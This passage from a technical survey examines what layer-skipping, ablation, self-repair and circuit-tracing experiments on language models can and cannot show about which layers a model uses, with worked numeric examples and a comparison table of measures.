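where $\xi$ is the lead of the top token's logit over the next one and $D$ is the largest distance between the top token's row in the output matrix and any other row. If the lead is half as large, the cosine has to be four times closer to 1. A single similarity threshold therefore can't be equally safe for every token.

The sublayers that KnapSpec skips differ between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, counting layers from 0, it almost never skipped the MLP of layer 13, either sublayer of layers 14 and 15, or the attention of layer 16. Layer 15 is also one of two layers that Nepal and colleagues found critical for this model's arithmetic. In Qwen3-8B, KnapSpec almost always kept the MLP of layer 4 and often skipped the attention of layer 10. Some of the sublayers it skipped least in Llama are in the middle of the model, so the general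 rule that middle layers are redundant is too broad.

KnapSpec skips more attention sublayers as the context gets longer because they become slower. This doesn't imply that they matter less to the model's output. Cha and colleagues timed Llama-3.1-8B on one graphics card and found that an attention sublayer takes about 1.3 times as long as an MLP at 1,000 tokens of context and 5.2 times as long at 16,000. The fastest skip pattern depends on the hardware as well as the model.

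KnapSpec's acceptance rates are high, from 91% to 97% on long documents with Llama-3.1-8B. However, the program stops drafting when the probability of the top token falls below 0.7, which leaves many of the hardest tokens to the full model. An early-exit method called DEL had an acceptance rate of 0.1% on the same tests. DEL was designed for models trained to exit early, and it may also have chosen a very early exit. Even so, the contrast fits the evidence from the logit lens. An ordinary model can work without many of its sublayers if its last layers still run, but its own output matrix can't decode the vectors at an early exit.

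### The audit of ConfLayers and SWIFT

SWIFT is another drafting method that searches for layers to skip while the model generates text. Sikdar (2026), in *A Rigor-Matched Audit of Periodic-Step Layer Skipping for Efficient LLM Inference*, compared it with ConfLayers on two small Qwen2.5 models. Each score is the average of three runs with 100 questions. On GSM8K, the share of correct answers was:

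| Model | Plain decoding | ConfLayers, as implemented | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 18.0% | 14.7% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.3% | 7.7% | 30.7% |

Sikdar concludes that SWIFT is more accurate and faster than ConfLayers. But the audit describes ConfLayers as an early-exit method that emits a token at the first sufficiently confident layer, without a check by the full model. In Amer and colleagues' method, the full model checks every draft. The 7.7% is therefore a result for unchecked early exit, and it adds to the evidence that confidence rules can severely reduce accuracy on arithmetic.

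The audit calls SWIFT lossless, so SWIFT's accuracy should match that of plain decoding apart from chance, but it was 12 points higher on the smaller model and 11 points lower on the larger one. If the 300 answers in each cell are treated as independent, these gaps are about 3.6 and 2.7 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The likely causes are an error in the adapted SWIFT code or a difference in prompts, answer length or scoring.

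The timings are inconsistent too. According to the text, ConfLayers had a shorter total time than SWIFT in three of four comparisons, but the table shows this in only two. For ConfLayers on news summaries with the smaller model, the time for inference alone (10.9 seconds) exceeds the total (10.2 seconds). Sikdar's idea of separating the time spent searching for layers from the time spent generating text is still good, since the search took 9–19% of SWIFT's time.

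In the same audit, LayerRoute on the larger model answered only one of 300 GSM8K questions correctly, although its text was fluent. LayerRoute's favourable perplexity on the smaller model would not have predicted this. For SWIFT, the most useful test would compare its output with that of plain decoding when both choose the most probable token at every step. The two texts should be identical apart from rounding effects, and the first differing token would show where to look for the error.

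## Does a layer that can be skipped do nothing?

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens. Token A has a logit of 8 and token B has 5, and two of the layers each add 2 to A's logit and nothing to B's:

| Layers removed | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 0.95 | A |
| one | 6 | 5 | 0.73 | A |
| both | 4 | 5 | 0.27 | B |

Removing either layer alone leaves token A on top, so both layers would seem unnecessary if we checked only the top token. But removing both changes the top token. A has more support than it needs to stay on top, and testing one layer at a time can't show how much of the excess comes from each layer.

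The probability is more informative because it falls even when only one layer is missing. A model that always writes its most probable token would produce the same text, but one that samples would write B 27% of the time instead of 5%.

If A is correct, the prediction loss, $-\ln P(A)$, rises by 0.26 with either layer missing and by 1.26 with both missing. The joint increase is more than twice the sum of the separate increases, even though each layer adds a fixed amount to the logit. A joint increase larger than the sum is therefore not enough to show that two layers interact.

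### Removing layers together

In real models too, removing several layers together often increases perplexity by more than the sum of their separate effects. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, Garcia found that deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%. Independent effects would compound to about 18%, but deleting all three together raised it by 22.3%.

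*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) tested 31 of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B and found that deleting any one of 21 of them raised perplexity by less than half a point. These 21 layers can't all be unused, because the Llama-2 models drop to chance accuracy on MMLU after losing about half their layers, even with retraining.

The most thorough measurements come from Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*. They divided the layers of four models into groups of two and evaluated about 53,000 combinations of deleted groups. If $c$ is the increase in loss, the interaction between groups $i$ and $j$ is

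$$c(\{i,j\}) - c(\{i\}) - c(\{j\})$$

For most groups of layers, deleting two neighbouring groups together did more damage than the sum of deleting each alone, while for groups more than about ten layers apart the combined damage was close to that sum. Among a few critical groups, usually the first ones, the combined damage was far less than the sum, because deleting any one of them ruins the model and deleting another adds little further damage. A layer can therefore look harmless just because the model was already broken when the experimenter removed it.

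Su and colleagues tested whether the shape of the loss function explains the positive interactions, as it does for tokens A and B, and rejected that explanation. It also predicted an interaction between distant layers, where they found none. The change in the logits when neighbouring layers were both missing differed by 50–70% from the sum of the changes when each was missing alone, so the interaction arises in the network itself.

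Adding up the damage from removing layers one at a time can also overstate the damage from removing them together. *Accordion* (2026) studies a model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing the second pass of three adjacent layers did only 15–33% as much damage as the three separate removals added together. For three layers spaced apart, the figure was 96–103%. At the low end of 15%, removing one layer's second pass did on average more than twice as much damage as removing all three. The second passes that remained must have made the prediction worse, so a single removal did more damage than the removed pass had contributed.

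### When later components compensate

Each of the two layers in the opening example adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. In a real model, removing a component changes the input to later components, which may then change what they add. If that change makes up for part of the loss, researchers call it self-repair. Ablation is the removal or replacement of a component's output.

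In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and compared two measures of each sublayer's importance. The direct effect is what the sublayer's output adds to the top token's logit through the output step alone. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the sublayer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

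In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though a removal can also disrupt later layers, which would tend to make the total effect larger. After an ablation, a later attention sublayer often added more to the top token's logit, and late MLPs, which lower that logit in the intact model, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these changes were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a sublayer that directly adds 1 to the logit would then lower it by only about 0.3, so the sublayer would seem to contribute less than it does.

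"The Hydra Effect" reports that much of the compensation for an ablated layer came from MLPs. The later changes tracked the size of the lost direct effect most closely at layer 23, where it explained 92% of their variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLPs that lowered the top token's logit less than usual.

McGrath and colleagues also ruled out dropout as an explanation, because the model they studied was trained without it. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which could teach the network to cope with missing components.

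Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single attention heads and ordinary text. They ablated each head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens and ran similar tests on other models. Their measure compares the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect (DE):

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

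If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many late heads showed self-repair in all the model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, removing the head raised the correct logit.

Part of this repair involves no other head or MLP. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, and the normalisation step before the output matrix then scales up what remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling divisors before and after the ablation, and nothing else responds, then

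$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the correct token has a logit of 15, a head directly adds 0.5 of that, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

This kind of repair protects the answer less than the answer's logit suggests. The normalisation step rescales all the tokens' logits together, so a lead of 3 over the next-highest token grows by only 0.06. Measuring this lead instead of the answer's logit alone avoids most of the problem.

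### Dormant backups or standing counterweights?

A later component might do nothing until an earlier one fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied such backups in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, help the model complete this sentence with "Mary". The logit for "Mary" is originally 2.57 higher than the logit for "John", and removing the name movers changes this difference by only 0.28. Eight other heads compensate, and removing them along with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

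Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component while the main components are present. Its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone can all be identical. Their method measures each component's effect with the main components present and again with them removed, and looks for an increase. It ranked a backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. For layers, this means that skipping every layer one at a time can still miss a backup.

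A component can also have many backups. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated five induction heads, which help a model continue repeated patterns, in GPT-2 Large. This removed only 3.6% of the benefit the model gets from repetition. Ablating the whole group of 184 connected heads removed all of it, while ablating 184 heads from outside the group removed about 24%.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair usually doesn't involve anything switching on. They tested Gemma-2-9B-it and the same three instruction-tuned models in which Shemiranifar looked for voids. The models had to judge statements true or false, and one or two MLP neurons in each accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues gradually changed these neurons' signal and measured how much each of 81 later components then contributed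 to the verdict. Their proposed rule for component $r$ is a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The signal is intact at $\lambda = 1$, no longer distinguishes true from false at 0, and has the value for the opposite verdict at −1. The term $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the two settings between them with a median error of 9% of each component's range, whereas a backup that switches on would give a flat line with a sudden rise.

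Of the 81 components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these had a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights because they oppose the signal in the intact model and oppose it less as the signal weakens. The proportion may not be typical, since the team chose components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. The team also found that seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 Small's name task followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. This conflicts with the description of that circuit's backups as dormant.

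With either mechanism, a small drop is poor evidence that the removed component did nothing. If one layer adds 2 to A's logit and a later layer subtracts 1.4 in response, removing the first layer also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.6. That is the effect of removing the layer, although the layer itself contributed 2.

How strongly a model compensates can depend on its size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of name task in six Pythia models. They estimated the effect of ablating enough heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, would restore all of it, and the right name's lead would end slightly larger than before. The largest, with 12 billion, would still lose 0.38 logits.

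The difference came partly from heads that reduce the answer's lead, by 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one. Weakening their effect could therefore restore much less of the lead in the large model. This makes it risky to extend single-component results from small models to larger ones. The experiments cover only one task, but Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues found a similar trend in OPT, a second model family.

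### Damage from unfamiliar inputs

A large drop in performance can also mislead. Skipping a layer may give the later layers a vector unlike any they processed in training, and they may handle it badly even if the skipped layer contributed nothing specific to the prompt. Massive activations are an extreme case. Zeroing them ruined Mistral-7B's predictions, but replacing them with their averages usually did little harm, so the later layers mainly depended on the usual values being present.

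One can therefore divide a layer's update into a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

$$u(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zeroing an update removes both its mean $\mu$ and its input-dependent part $\delta(x)$, while replacing the update with its mean removes only $\delta(x)$. Patching in the update from another input $x'$ keeps $\mu$ and replaces $\delta(x)$ with $\delta(x')$.

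The three methods can give very different results for the same layer. Suppose one of the layers in the opening example adds 2 to A's lead on this prompt, 1.5 on average, and −1 on a prompt where B is correct:

| Intervention | Added to A's lead | A's lead | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 3 | 0.95 |
| skipping the layer, or zeroing its update | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| replacing the update with its mean | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
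| patching from the prompt where B is correct | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Skipping is the right test for an engineer who plans to skip the layer, because the test matches the planned use. But for measuring what information the layer adds, skipping has a drawback. It sets the layer's contribution to zero, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out is an arbitrary value. Zeroing can also strongly affect normalisation. When Rushing and Nanda zeroed one head of Pythia-160M, the final normalisation step amplified the remaining logits on every token they examined, compared with 91% of tokens when they patched the head instead.

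Mean replacement keeps the model closer to its usual state, but the result depends on which prompts go into the average. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that the mean preserves whatever is constant across those prompts. If every prompt asks for a capital city, the mean update can still carry the information that the answer is a capital to later layers, so the test doesn't measure that part of what the layer does. The average may also depend on a token's position, so *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate mean for each position over 20,000 samples.

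Patching replaces a layer's update with one the same layer produced on another prompt, though that update may not fit the rest of the current prompt. It is most informative when the two prompts differ only in the fact of interest, because any change in the output then comes from that difference. Unrelated prompts give noisy results, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacements for each prompt.

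Unfamiliar inputs are also a common explanation for why the effect of removing several layers differs from the sum of their individual effects. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) attributes this difference to the way each removal disturbs the vectors that later layers receive. Su and colleagues tested a simple version of this explanation by replacing the removed layers with their mean updates, and the interaction between neighbouring layers remained. They also found that the interaction had little to do with how much of the missing update later layers restored, and concluded that it comes from the lost computation. However, mean updates correct only the average shift, so the vectors could still be unfamiliar in other ways.

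### What recovery after retraining shows

Brief retraining often restores much of a shortened model's performance, but, as with the healed models of Gromov and colleagues, the remaining layers may have learned to do without the missing ones. Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers in three ways and then fine-tuned for up to ten epochs. On their scale, 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score:

| Layers removed | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by cosine | Chosen at random |
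|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.5 | 59.6 | nearly as good |
| 50% | 42.2 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

After retraining, performance hardly depended on which quarter of the layers had been removed. This recovery does not show that the removed layers were unused. If it did, one could split the layers into four random quarters, remove each in turn from the original model, retrain the rest, and conclude that every layer was unused.

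Su and colleagues saw the same convergence when they deleted 10 of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B. Two choices of which layers to delete gave perplexities of 68.7 and 54.3 after a simple linear repair. After 200 steps of LoRA fine-tuning, the perplexities were 34.4 and 34.2.

The linear repair is more informative than retraining because it allows much less new learning. It fits one matrix per gap so that the layer before the gap approximately reproduces the missing layers' output. Su and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 12 layers missing, chosen to do the least damage without repair. Perplexity fell from 84.2 to 44.1, compared with 13.7 for the full model, which means the repair undid about a third of the increase in log loss. Some of that improvement probably came from giving later layers more familiar inputs, but the matrices also approximate the missing computation, and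 the experiment can't separate the two causes. In Gemma-3-4B with eight layers missing, the same repair made perplexity slightly worse.

The repair also changed which layers were best to remove. Without it, the best choice of eight or more layers was always two or three separate blocks. With it, the best choice was a single block or one block plus another run of layers. The original model was the same in both cases, so which layers are most removable depends partly on the repair.

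When a model doesn't fully recover after losing layers, the reason is also unclear. Shrestha and colleagues used Block Influence scores to choose which layers to remove from a Llama model, then retrained it on answers generated by the original model. The retrained model kept 91.4% of the original's average score on classification tasks but recovered much less of its ability to reason in writing. Reasoning may need the missing depth, or just more training than the model received. Training the intact model on the same answers would at least show how much of any gain comes from the new data.

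### Tracing a two-step recall

Skip tests measure how much the output changes, but they don't identify what a layer computed. Circuit tracing sometimes can. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses it to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

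Their method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the model's MLPs with 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as Texas. It keeps the original attention patterns and adds error terms for whatever the features do not reproduce. Lindsey and colleagues then drew a graph of how strongly the features influence one another on this prompt. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas, another from Texas and "capital" to "Austin", and a shortcut that bypassed Texas.

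The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested it on the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The last test is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. Counting the layers used could not establish this, because a finding that this prompt needs 20 layers would fit the two-step path and the shortcut equally well.

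Circuit evidence can also help explain why a model gives the same answer when a layer is skipped. Suppose the model still answers "Austin" without a certain layer. If the Texas features are as strong as before, the layer probably wasn't needed to identify the state. If they weaken and then recover in later layers, those layers have compensated. If they disappear and do not recover, the shortcut or some other path must have produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues did not run this experiment, which would directly combine circuit evidence with evidence from layer skipping.

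Circuit tracing is much less general than skipping layers. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. A feature can also contribute to several layers, so a graph doesn't translate easily into a number of layers used. One two-step example doesn't show that models generally use more depth for questions with more steps, so the example is compatible with the flat depth scores that Csordás and colleagues found.

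They also describe a simpler test that applies to any prompt. It subtracts one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer and measures how much the later layer's update changes, without passing the change any further. In Llama 3.1 70B, the test found scattered pairs of layers, some far apart, in which the later layer builds directly on the earlier one. It doesn't identify what information passes between them.

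### What each measure can support

The common measures each support a narrower claim than "the model used this layer":

| Measure | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the vector's length | The layer made the vector longer or shorter | Whether the layer changed the vector's direction or affected the output |
| Cosine between the layer's input and output | The layer turned the vector by a large or small angle | Whether later layers amplified a small turn, or the output ignored a large one |
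| Effect of a skip on the current token's probabilities | This prediction changes by this amount when the layer is missing and later layers can respond | How much the layer contributed before any compensation, and whether the model needs it when other layers are missing |
| Effect of a skip on later tokens | Later positions depend on what the layer did at earlier ones | Whether the current prediction needed the layer |
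| Lens reading | This lens can decode the answer at this depth | Whether the model itself uses that information, and whether later layers would change the answer |
| Accuracy after removal | The shortened model can or can't do this task under this scoring method | Whether the original model used the layer, especially if the shortened one was retrained |
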